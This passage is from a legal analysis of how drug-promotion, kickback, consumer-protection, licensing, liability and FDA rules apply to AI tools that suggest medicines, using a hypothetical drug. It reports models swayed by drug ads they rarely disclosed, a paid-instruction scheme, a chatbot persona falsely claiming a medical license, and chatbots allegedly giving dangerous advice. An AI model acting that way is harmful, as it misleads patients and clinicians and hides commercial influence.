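4. The defendant acted "knowingly and willfully". Broadly, this means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, although the defendant need not have known about this particular statute.

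The word "recommending" brings AI vendors within the law's reach. A vendor's product may recommend treatments, even though the vendor doesn't prescribe and usually has no drug to sell. Several appeals courts have also held that a payment can be illegal if even one of its purposes was to induce business. A vendor therefore couldn't necessarily defend itself by showing that the money also paid for useful software.

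These elements don't depend on whether the recommendation is true or the use is approved. The free-speech defense that succeeded in *Caronia* would be much weaker here, because the offense is exchanging money for a recommendation. A kickback can also make the resulting bills to Medicare or Medicaid false under the False Claims Act. Courts disagree about whether the government must then prove that the doctor would not have prescribed the drug without the kickback. That would be hard to prove if the doctor had read several other sources besides the AI's answer.

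Because Practice Fusion made a deal with prosecutors, no jury tested the theory that a software vendor "recommends" a drug by displaying an alert. A later case, *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), suggests how a vendor might fight that theory. A federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a medical equipment distributor who had paid marketing firms to find Medicare patients. The patients' doctors still decided whether to prescribe the equipment, and the marketing firms had no real power over the doctors.

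An AI vendor could argue that its users are just as independent. But *Sorensen* was about payments for referrals, not recommendations. A doctor who asks a tool for advice is also likely to give its answer more weight than an unrequested form from a marketing firm. The argument would be weaker still if the vendor had told the drug company, as Practice Fusion did, that its software would increase prescriptions.

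### OpenEvidence and advertising to doctors

The second Cestramide setting, a free, ad-funded search tool for doctors, resembles OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with citations to medical literature and is free for verified US clinicians. About 65% of US doctors used OpenEvidence in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to company figures given to NBC News and quoted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. In an outside survey of 1,000 physicians in 2025, 45% reported using it, according to a New York Times article republished in the Miami Herald as *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026).

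Drug and device companies pay for most of this. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates in its profile *OpenEvidence* that the company's revenue reached an annual rate of $300 million in July 2026, twice the rate at the end of 2025. OpenEvidence's ad prices reach $1,000 or more per thousand views. Advertisers buy short video ads matched to what the doctor is searching for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. Doctors see ads during the roughly five seconds they wait for an answer, and the company told the Times that ads accompany only 5% of questions.

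These figures are hard to reconcile. Doctors were asking about 30 million questions a month in spring 2026, so 5% would be 1.5 million questions with ads. Even at $1,000 per thousand views, one ad on each would bring in only $1.5 million a month, but Sacra's estimate implies $25 million. Either doctors see many more ads than the 5% figure implies, or some ads cost far more than that, or much of the revenue comes from something else.

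OpenEvidence (2024) promises "an impenetrable separation" between its answers and its ads. It says the two systems are fully unconnected and that advertisers cannot influence the answers. Its advertising policy, dated August 2024, nonetheless allows contextual ads, which match the subject on the screen, and native ads, a term that usually means ads styled to look like the content around them. The policy makes advertisers responsible for complying with the law, and the company can change the policy at any time by posting a new version.

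If the description is accurate, the arrangement is very different from Practice Fusion's, where sponsors shaped the clinical advice. But a doctor can't confirm from reading the answers that advertisers don't influence them. Even if they don't, ads can still be matched to the question, so the maker of Cestramide could pay to appear next to an answer about migraine.

Medical journals have a stricter standard. The main international group of journal editors considers it best practice not to sell ads meant to appear beside editorial content on the same product. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* quotes this rule and adds that some AI tools for clinicians do what the editors advise against. EBSCO sells a competing subscription product, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the editors' rule predates these tools. In a commentary summarized by Populer, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello similarly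 call for clear labels, oversight by health systems, and strict limits on targeting ads by the doctor's query. They also acknowledge that advertising gives access to clinicians whose institutions don't pay for a subscription.

Hospitals are now connecting ad-supported AI tools to patient records. Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that OpenEvidence began offering all US hospitals free integration with their record systems in December 2026. According to Sacra, three earlier hospital deployments run on the ad-supported model, and OpenEvidence is developing a separate version without ads. At one of the three, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, clinicians can search the literature using details from a patient's chart, including current medications. A hospital that accepts the free version should find out whether those details can affect which ads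 appear.

General chatbots have also started to carry ads. Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, describes a service, set up with OpenAI, that helps US health systems advertise in ChatGPT. Those advertisers sell medical services rather than drugs, but the kickback statute also covers services that a federal program may pay for.

### What happens when a model reads a drug ad

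A controlled study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai and Harvard, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026, found that ads influence some models, which makes it more important to separate ads from answers. According to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), the researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. They presented each case either alone or immediately after a real drug ad clearly labeled as advertising, and changed nothing else.

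Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. In four instances, a model went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. Jeannot (2026), a Swiss physician, points out in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, an account of the paper, that the ad described the product without asking the model to recommend it.

The average hides large differences between companies. Jeannot gives these results for the models, all in their versions of February 2026:

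| Models | Effect of the ad on choosing the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Three Google Gemini models | Up by more than 20 percentage points |
| OpenAI models | Up by 3 to 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No clear effect |

The companies have since released newer models, so the table is a poor guide to which chatbot is safest today. But it does show that language models don't have to be susceptible to ads. A vendor can choose a more resistant model, or test its product with and without ads, as the researchers recommend.

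Users would have had trouble noticing the influence. In a subset of responses where the models explained their choice in their own words, only 29.9% mentioned the ad, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% in other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change. Most of the shift was between clinically appropriate treatments, so a doctor who checked an answer against a guideline would have found nothing wrong.

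The researchers put the ad in the text that the model read, so the study doesn't show that an ad affects answers when it appears on a doctor's screen but never reaches the model, as OpenEvidence says is the case with its product. They tested no specialized medical tools and used only one ad and one question in each conversation. They did not examine whether the changed answers affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health.

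They also did not test whether an ad makes a model more likely to recommend an unapproved use. The ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs, which is somewhat reassuring. But they did change models' choices among reasonable options, and a model might treat Cestramide for migraine as one of those, since two small trials support it and one doesn't. If so, a lawful ad about seizures could make a model more likely to suggest Cestramide for migraine.

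### Five ways to buy influence, by legal risk

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes static ads, which don't change the answer, from "generative advertisements", which are answers a model composes from both the user's question and sponsored information. This distinction is useful for comparing legal risks because the more a payment affects the answer, the more it looks like payment for a recommendation. The ranking below runs from the lowest risk for the vendor to the highest. It is an inference from the kickback and promotion rules, because courts have yet to work out how those rules apply to language models.

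| Form of influence | Risk for the vendor | Risk for the drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing material for models to pick up | Very low | Low for honest research, high for disguised marketing |
| Separate labeled ad | Low | Low for an approved use, higher if the ad targets an unapproved one |
| Ad that the model can read | Moderate, and higher once the vendor knows the effect | Moderate, and higher if influence on answers is part of the deal |
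| Paid ranking | High | High |
| Paid wording | Very high | Very high |

#### Publishing for the models

A drug company can try to influence answers without paying the vendor. More published articles about Cestramide and migraine could lead to more answers that mention the drug. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models favored familiar brands over other products with the same active ingredient. This preference was associated with the brands' status and online visibility, but that doesn't prove that publicity caused the recommendations.

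The industry has noticed the new route to doctors. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* (2026) describes a keynote on how information reaches the point of care, which an adviser to OpenEvidence's chief executive gave at a 2026 meeting of medical publication professionals. The subject is a legitimate one for these professionals, who help to get trial results into journals, where doctors and software can find them.

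The vendor faces little risk here because it receives no payment. The drug company's risk depends on what it publishes and why. Reporting all three Cestramide trials is ordinary science, even if chatbots then repeat the results. Paying doctors to sign ghostwritten articles about migraine, as Parke-Davis allegedly did with Neurontin, would be much riskier. A marketing plan to fill the web with such articles so that chatbots would recommend Cestramide could be evidence that the company intended the drug for migraine. If the payments were also meant to reward the doctors for prescribing, they could be kickbacks.

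#### A separate labeled ad

Here the vendor sells space or time on the screen, and the model never sees the ad. The vendor's best protection is to charge a market price that doesn't depend on how many prescriptions follow. Federal regulations contain "safe harbors" from the kickback statute, and the one for service contracts has similar conditions. A fee for each new Cestramide patient would be much harder to defend, because it would tie the vendor's income directly to prescribing.

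A drug company's ad that recommended Cestramide for migraine would clearly break the advertising rule. An ad that mentions only seizures is harder to judge if the company pays to show it to doctors who ask about migraine. Even if every word matched the label, the company would need to explain why it was paying to reach doctors who were asking about another disease. One such purchase would prove little, because some doctors who treat migraine also treat epilepsy. The company's explanation would be much weaker if it paid to show the ad only alongside migraine questions.

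The vendor would also know about the targeting it sold. That knowledge alone wouldn't make it a party to misbranding, but its sales presentations could become evidence. If the vendor had advertised its ability to reach doctors "considering Cestramide for migraine", prosecutors could use the phrase to show what both companies thought the ad was for.

#### An ad that the model can read

A vendor might put an ad into the model's input deliberately, or by accident if the software passes along everything on the page. The drug company would then get a better chance of a recommendation along with the ad it paid for. In a kickback case, if neither company knew the ad had this effect, it would be hard to show that either had acted willfully or that the payment was for a recommendation.

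Since the Mount Sinai results appeared, it is harder for a vendor to defend itself by claiming it didn't know ads could change a model's answers. A vendor that tested its product, found that ads changed the answers and kept selling ads would be in a worse position than one that fixed the problem. A vendor that avoids testing might remain ignorant for a while, but a prosecutor could ask why it skipped such a simple check. The vendor could remove most of this risk by keeping ads out of the model's input.

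If the drug company's ad discussed only seizures, an unplanned off-label suggestion by the AI would be weak evidence of the company's intent. The company's position would change if it had bought the ad because the vendor promised it would affect the AI's answers. The advertising rule might then cover the answer as well as the ad.

#### Paid ranking

In paid ranking, the drug company pays for its product to appear higher in a list of treatments, or for the software to favor certain studies. *Advertising in AI systems* calls the second practice "paid visibility". If the maker of Cestramide paid the vendor to retrieve the two favorable trials ahead of the third, the model could accurately summarize what it received and still give a slanted answer.

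Paying an AI vendor for a more prominent recommendation comes close to the Practice Fusion arrangement, in which sponsors allegedly chose the guidelines behind an alert and the conditions that triggered it. The vendor would have trouble claiming not to know what the payment was for. Labeling the result "sponsored" might help show that nobody meant to deceive the doctor, but it wouldn't make a kickback legal, because the Anti-Kickback Statute covers payments made "overtly or covertly".

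A vendor can also pay publishers for access to their journals. Such a payment isn't a kickback merely because the journals contain articles about drugs. It would be a concern if a drug company paid to have its own material included or placed first.

There is little evidence so far of commercial steering in consumer health chatbots. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of commercial influence on AI answers, found two health studies that looked at commercial structure or repeated selection of brands, but neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. The evidence is stronger in other fields. In one study of code generation, models silently replaced the service a user had specified with another. Those results show that steering is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in medicine.

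#### Paid wording

The greatest risk comes from letting the drug company pay to write or edit the answer. Practice Fusion's sponsors allegedly drafted the text of some alerts. With a language model, the sponsor could instead pay the vendor to add an instruction such as "mention Cestramide when a patient has failed two migraine drugs", and the model would write the final text, in different words each time.

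The vendor is being paid for a recommendation almost as directly as possible, and it might also count as the drug company's representative. The drug company would face the same kickback charge for making the payment. If the answer suggested Cestramide for migraine, the company would also have supplied direct evidence that it was offering the drug for an unapproved use. It could hardly call the answer an accident of training, because its own instruction produced it.

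A payment would not be a kickback if no federal program could pay for the drug. That exception would rarely help the maker of an epilepsy drug such as Cestramide, which Medicare and Medicaid would normally cover for seizures. The company might argue that the programs don't cover it for migraine, but the instruction could also lead to prescriptions that they do cover. The misbranding case wouldn't depend on who paid for the prescriptions.

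#### When the vendor has its own drug

A vendor could also have a financial interest in an answer without taking money from a drug company. Sacra reports that OpenEvidence is developing its own treatments for rare cancers. A vendor that brought a drug to market would have a reason to recommend that drug even if it ran no ads. The vendor's own intent would then count, as a drug company's does when it runs the chatbot, and a promise to keep advertisers away from the answers would no longer address the main conflict of interest.

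## When the developer has no drug to sell

Most developers of general chatbots have no drug to sell. In the third Cestramide setting, a patient with migraine consults a general chatbot whose owner has no drug, no contract with the maker and no share in any sale. US law on off-label promotion hardly applies to this company. European law might apply, as might US laws unrelated to drug promotion.

### Which elements fail

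The checklist for unlawful promotion gives these results for the general chatbot:

| Question | Answer for the chatbot's owner | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it sell the drug or represent a seller? | No | A contract to speak for the maker |
| Does a responsible company intend the drug for migraine? | The answer doesn't show this, because the maker had no part in it | The maker's sales staff tell doctors to ask the chatbot about migraine |
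| Is the answer labeling or advertising? | Almost certainly not | The owner adds a button for ordering Cestramide |
| Did the owner ship or deliver the drug, or cause someone to? | No | The owner helps to run the sale |
| Did it knowingly cause improper bills to a government program? | Very unlikely | The owner learns that its answers are producing such bills and changes nothing |

Most of these failures follow from the first. The chatbot's engineers are not legally responsible for Cestramide's labeling, so even if they hoped that every migraine patient would try the drug, their hopes would not give it a new intended use. If the maker's sales staff sent doctors to the chatbot, that would be evidence against the maker, but the developer would still not be responsible for the labeling.

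The last question, about the False Claims Act, doesn't depend on the first. The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a developer can't protect itself just by avoiding the facts. But the developer usually doesn't know whether the patient is on Medicaid or what happened after the chat.

### Causing, aiding or speaking for a seller

A prosecutor could instead try to tie the developer to someone else's offense. Section 331 prohibits "causing" a misbranded drug to enter commerce, and the Supreme Court read the drug statute broadly in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), upholding the conviction of a drug company's president because the law covers anyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction, even someone unaware of wrongdoing. But the transaction must still involve a misbranded or otherwise unlawful drug. If the maker ships Cestramide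 only for seizures and labels it correctly, there is no offense for the developer to have caused.

Section 331(k) looks more promising for the prosecutor, but it depends on the same elements that have already failed. It prohibits acts that misbrand a drug while someone holds it for sale after interstate shipment, for instance on a pharmacy shelf. The prosecutor could argue that the chatbot's answer misbrands the pharmacy's stock of Cestramide, but the answer would still have to count as labeling or show a seller's intent.

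A developer can be guilty of aiding a crime only if someone commits one. Suppose a telehealth company is illegally selling Cestramide for migraine, and some of its customers first read about the drug in the general chatbot. The developer would be guilty of aiding that crime only if it helped the seller while intending the scheme to succeed. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, suggests that courts would be skeptical. The Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for aiding Islamic State simply by letting the group use services that were open to almost everyone.

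Conspiracy requires an agreement, although a jury can infer one. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully use, and encouraged him to buy in bulk. A developer that offers the same chatbot to everyone is very different from that wholesaler. It would be more like the wholesaler if it supplied the telehealth company's model, learned that the sales were illegal and then helped tune the assistant to recommend Cestramide.

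The developer might also count as the drug company's representative if the company pays it to influence the chatbot's answers about the drug. Ordinary business accounts wouldn't have that effect. Large developers probably have drug companies as customers, and the maker of Cestramide might pay for accounts that its staff use to write code or summarize meetings, but those payments aren't for speech about the drug. A contract to adjust the chatbot's answers on migraine could make the developer the maker's representative, and it would also raise the kickback problem.

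### Unpaid influencers and medical publishers

Under promotion law, the developer is in a similar position to an influencer who praises a drug without being paid. In 2015 Kim Kardashian recommended a morning-sickness drug on Instagram without mentioning its risks. She was a paid spokesperson, and FDA sent its warning letter to the drug's maker, Duchesnay. If she had been a customer with no link to the company, the same post would not have been Duchesnay's promotion.

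Medical publishers are an even better comparison. US law depends on independent parties to publish information about unapproved uses, because Medicaid relies on official reference lists. It would make little sense to treat every statement about those uses as promotion.

Editors choose the text of a reference book, every reader sees the same page, and other experts can criticize it. A chatbot can apply the literature to one patient's symptoms in an answer that nobody else sees. This difference makes the service look more like medical practice and makes it harder for the developer to claim a publisher's protection from product liability, but it doesn't make the developer a drug seller.

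### *Damgaard* and independent advertisers in Europe

European law starts from a different definition, which the Court of Justice of the European Union applied in *Damgaard* (2009). Frede Damgaard, a Danish journalist with an interest in alternative medicine, wrote on his website that a rosehip powder called Hyben Total relieved the pain of gout and arthrosis, and that it was on sale in Sweden and Norway. Danish authorities had refused to authorize it as a medicine. When they prosecuted him for illegal advertising, he replied that he did not work for the maker and had no interest in its sales.

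The Court held that his message could be advertising even though he was independent. Article 86 of the EU's medicines directive defines advertising as information, canvassing or inducement "designed to promote the prescription, supply, sale or consumption" of medicines. The definition covers a message's purpose and does not specify who must send it. The Court added that the directive exists to protect public health, which an independent person's advertising can also harm.

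This doesn't make every favorable statement an advertisement. The Court left it to the Danish court to decide whether Damgaard's statements were designed to promote the product, based on his relationship with the maker, the nature of his activity and the content of his message. The Court also considered freedom of expression, but allowed governments more room to restrict commercial speech than contributions to public debate.

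In Europe, *Damgaard* prevents a chatbot's developer from relying on the argument that it has no drug to sell, which works well in the United States. If the Cestramide answer were advertising, it would probably break the European rules that require advertising to match the approved product information and prohibit advertising prescription drugs to the general public.

The developer could still argue that it designed the chatbot to answer questions, not to increase sales of Cestramide. Damgaard chose to write about one product, while a general chatbot might discuss several treatments or none. The directive also excludes correspondence needed to answer a specific question about a particular medicine. That exclusion would more clearly cover a reply to a patient who asked whether Cestramide helps with migraine than a reply to one who asked an open question and was given the name of a drug.

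A later decision, *MSD Sharp & Dohme v Merckle* (2011), gives the developer some further support because the Court distinguished information that patients seek out from information that a company pushes at them. But that case concerned faithful copies of approved leaflets on a drug company's website, whereas the chatbot writes its own text about an unapproved use. Even so, an ordinary, balanced answer is probably not advertising in Europe either. The developer of a chatbot that kept urging patients to take one drug would face much greater legal risk there than in the United States, even if nobody had paid for the recommendation.

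### Deceptive claims about the chatbot

In US consumer protection law, the relevant product is usually the chatbot itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A developer that advertised its chatbot as reliable as a doctor would need evidence. In 2024 the FTC used this power against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's.

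The FTC would have a harder time challenging the Cestramide answer itself, because the developer isn't using it to sell the drug. The case would be stronger if the developer had promised that its health answers reflected all the evidence while knowing that they often left out unfavorable trials. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's review of this litigation, reports that the FTC began an inquiry into seven companies' companion chatbots in September 2025, but that inquiry is about effects on children and teenagers.

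States have similar laws and have been quicker to use them against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The central allegation, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), is that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation of its deceptive and unfair trade practices law. The ten counts also include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

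By June, a coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). A company spokesperson told the outlet that OpenAI was cooperating, took the states' concerns seriously, and intended to engage constructively with their attorneys general.

OpenAI can point to its October 2025 ban on using its products to provide medical advice, reported in Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*. Three months later it launched ChatGPT Health, which it describes as supporting medical care, not replacing it. States will probably argue that the company can't invite health questions and then rely on a policy that few users read. Medical disclaimers in the answers themselves have also become rare, falling from 26% of AI responses in 2022 to under 1% in 2025, according to figures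 cited in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*.

### Practicing medicine without a license

State licensing laws avoid the main obstacle to a promotion case because they apply even to people who aren't selling drugs. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania used one against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to invented characters. Brown notes in *No AI Law, No Problem* that the state did not rely on any new AI statute.

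According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

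Pennsylvania's statute prohibits practicing medicine without a license and, separately, claiming to be authorized to practice. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, and it is asking only for an order to stop, not damages. The Associated Press' *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) noted that the suit could raise the question of whether AI can practice medicine or merely repeats material from the internet. A court might not have to answer that, because a false license number is a problem either way.

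Character Technologies might argue that users know its characters are fictional. That argument is plausible for a pirate or a wizard, but weaker for a character who offers to assess depression and gives a license number when asked. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when a journalist prompted them.

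Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*, Kentucky alleges, among other things, that chatbots gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree.

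Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as WHP 580's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reported. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, with an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers that would probably cover Pennsylvania's request for an order. An order might matter less, though, if the company no longer owns the service.

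Unlike Emilie's claims, the Cestramide answer isn't presented as coming from a doctor, so a state couldn't use Pennsylvania's strongest argument. It would have to argue that suggesting a drug to a particular patient is itself medical practice.

Scott Winters, a Florida man and former pastor, is making that broader argument against OpenAI in California. He sued in July 2026 after nearly dying from blood clots in his lungs. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nervous system, and wrote him a personal recovery plan. It allegedly told him to stay in his recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had at least eight to ten more. Hours before the emergency, it described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". His doctors said that immobility had probably caused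 the clots.

Winters uses California's licensing law to support a negligence claim. If a defendant broke a safety statute, a California court can presume that it was careless, provided that:

1. the violation caused the injury,
2. the injury was of the kind that the statute was meant to prevent, and
3. the injured person belonged to the group that the statute was meant to protect.

The defendant can then try to show that it acted with reasonable care. Winters also relies on a newer California statute against AI systems that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional, but the statute took effect on January 1, 2026, almost six months after his emergency.

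OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. If Winters's account is accurate, the chatbot diagnosed him and directed his care over several months. A court could call that practicing medicine without also condemning a single answer that mentioned Cestramide and told the patient to ask her doctor. A rule that covered both would be hard to distinguish from a ban on useful medical information, which would raise free-speech problems.

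### Whether a chatbot is a defective product

Winters also claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn him of its dangers. Strict product liability would let him win without proving that OpenAI was careless, but only if the court treats the chatbot as a product.

Publishers have usually escaped this kind of liability. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims against the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* by two people who had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them more like a compass than a book, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot has features of both a book and a tool. Its answers consist of ideas, but Winters is also attacking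 its memory, its flattering style and the gradual disappearance of its warnings, which were design choices. A court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* has already let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed.

Other suits over medical advice combine the same theories:

- The parents of Sam Nelson, a student who died after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, sued in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT recommended Xanax for nausea from the kratom without warning that the combination could kill him, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*. Their complaint also treats the chatbot's dosing advice as unlicensed medical practice, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports.
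- David Rosenthal, from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was later hospitalized with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, published in October 2026.
- Another couple sued in late October over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

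The reported claims in these suits, and in those by Florida and Pennsylvania, don't include misbranding or off-label promotion. The Xanax allegation comes closest, because FDA approved the drug for anxiety and panic disorders, not nausea. But Nelson's parents object to the danger of the advice, and their case would be no weaker if the label had included that use. The tapering schedule isn't an off-label recommendation, but it may have been the more dangerous kind of advice.

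Proving causation may be difficult. Winters could follow the alleged advice by staying in his chair, but a migraine patient can't lawfully get Cestramide without a prescription. If her doctor considered the evidence and agreed to prescribe it, the developer would argue that the doctor's decision caused any injury. That defense would be weaker if the chatbot had told her to change the dose of a drug she already had at home.

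Developers may also blame users for leaving out important symptoms. ArentFox Schiff describes a 2026 randomized study by the Oxford Internet Institute in which people using chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time. When researchers gave the chatbots the full details directly, the chatbots made the correct diagnosis in 94% of cases. This supports the developers' point, but plaintiffs can also use it to argue that incomplete questions are predictable and that a well-designed chatbot would ask for the missing details.

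Winters wants a court to make OpenAI program ChatGPT to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. A blanket refusal would prevent some injuries but also withhold sound advice, as would a filter that blocks every off-label suggestion. When ArentFox Schiff reviewed the case, it was part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The allegations remain unproven, and the Petrie-Flom Center notes that no court has yet said what standard of care a reasonable AI system should meet.

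### Does Section 230 protect generated answers?

A developer may argue that a 1996 statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, blocks many of these claims. Under the statute, nobody may treat the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". This is why a social network is generally not liable for a user's false post about Cestramide. A company loses this protection for content it helped create, because the definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

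One argument for protecting chatbots is that they answer users' questions with information other people wrote. Here, that information came from the Cestramide trials, the review and the patients' forum posts. Search engines also select and shorten other people's writing, and courts have often protected online services that use neutral tools to organize it. Without protection, a developer that could be sued over any of millions of health answers might stop its chatbot from answering health questions, even when the answers would help.

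But no other person wrote the answer that the patient read. The model generated it, leaving out the third trial, and the developer trained the model. If a user wrote the description of Emilie as a psychiatrist, Character Technologies might claim protection for that description, but apparently nobody supplied the false license number. During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content is unprotected because it goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

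The argument against protection seems stronger when a chatbot writes a new recommendation than when a search tool displays an exact passage from a journal, because the words in that passage clearly came from the journal. If an answer mixes quotation and summary, some sentences could be protected and others not.

Some claims would survive even if courts held that Section 230 protects generated answers. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own advertising, so Florida could still challenge what OpenAI said about ChatGPT's safety. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court also allowed a design claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because the claim didn't depend on anyone else's content. Section 230 also has no effect on federal criminal law, so it wouldn't protect a developer from prosecution for misbranding or kickbacks, though a developer with no drug to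 sell and no money from drugmakers has much better defenses against those charges.

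## When the AI itself counts as a medical device

FDA may regulate a developer's software as a medical device even if the developer sells no drugs and has no connection to a drugmaker. The federal drug statute also covers medical devices, which it defines as instruments, machines and similar articles "intended for use in the diagnosis" or treatment or prevention of disease. FDA has long applied this definition to software. A company whose software meets the definition may need FDA's permission before selling it.

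The software's intended use and the drug's are separate but easy to confuse. When a general chatbot suggests Cestramide for migraine, the drug's intended use stays the same because its maker had no part in the answer. But the answer may be evidence that the chatbot's owner intends it for treating disease. If a sales representative recommends Cestramide for migraine instead, the drug may acquire a new intended use, and there is no software to regulate.

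Whether an AI counts as a medical device doesn't depend on the drug's label. A program that recommends Cestramide for seizures is as much a tool for treating disease as one that recommends it for migraine.

### The exemption for clinicians' software

In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support from the device definition. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the drug statute, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads it. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

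1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as published studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

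FDA's interpretation is not binding. After giving notice and taking comments, the health secretary can also remove the exemption from a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

Of the five Cestramide settings, the hospital record system used by the neurologist is probably the best candidate for the exemption.

Software that reads only the written chart does not violate the ban on analyzing images and signals. It may use a radiologist's report that a brain scan was normal, because FDA counts the report as medical information. If the software analyzed the scan itself, it would be a device no matter how cautious its drug advice was.

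The medical information criterion is harder to meet. The statute mentions peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines, so the published Cestramide trials should qualify. FDA adds that other information has to be similarly verified, reliable, supported by evidence and "not omitting material information". A system that retrieved only the two favorable trials would be unlikely to meet that last requirement. A model that answered from its training alone would also be a problem, because the vendor couldn't show whether the suggestion came from the trials or from patients' forum posts. Faruq and Deoras (2026) gave a comparable example in an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Software that drafts a radiology report with a specific diagnosis fails this criterion if nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources.

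Under the third criterion, the software may inform a professional's judgment but may not replace or direct it. FDA accepts a list of treatment options, ranked or unranked, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The Cestramide answer names a single drug. The word "may" makes the answer sound less like an order, but the answer is still arguably a specific treatment output. A list that included Cestramide along with approved drugs the patient hasn't tried would be more likely to meet the criterion.

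The answer clearly fails the independent-review criterion, because it gives the neurologist nothing to review. FDA recommends explaining who the software is for, what patient data it uses, how the developer built and tested it, and what information about the patient is missing. Two examples in the guidance show how much detail FDA expects:

- A program ranks approved cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It can be exempt because it gives the oncologist the full study reports, a summary of how strong each study is, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on the drugs' labels.
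- A program ranks depression treatments in much the same way. It is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings.

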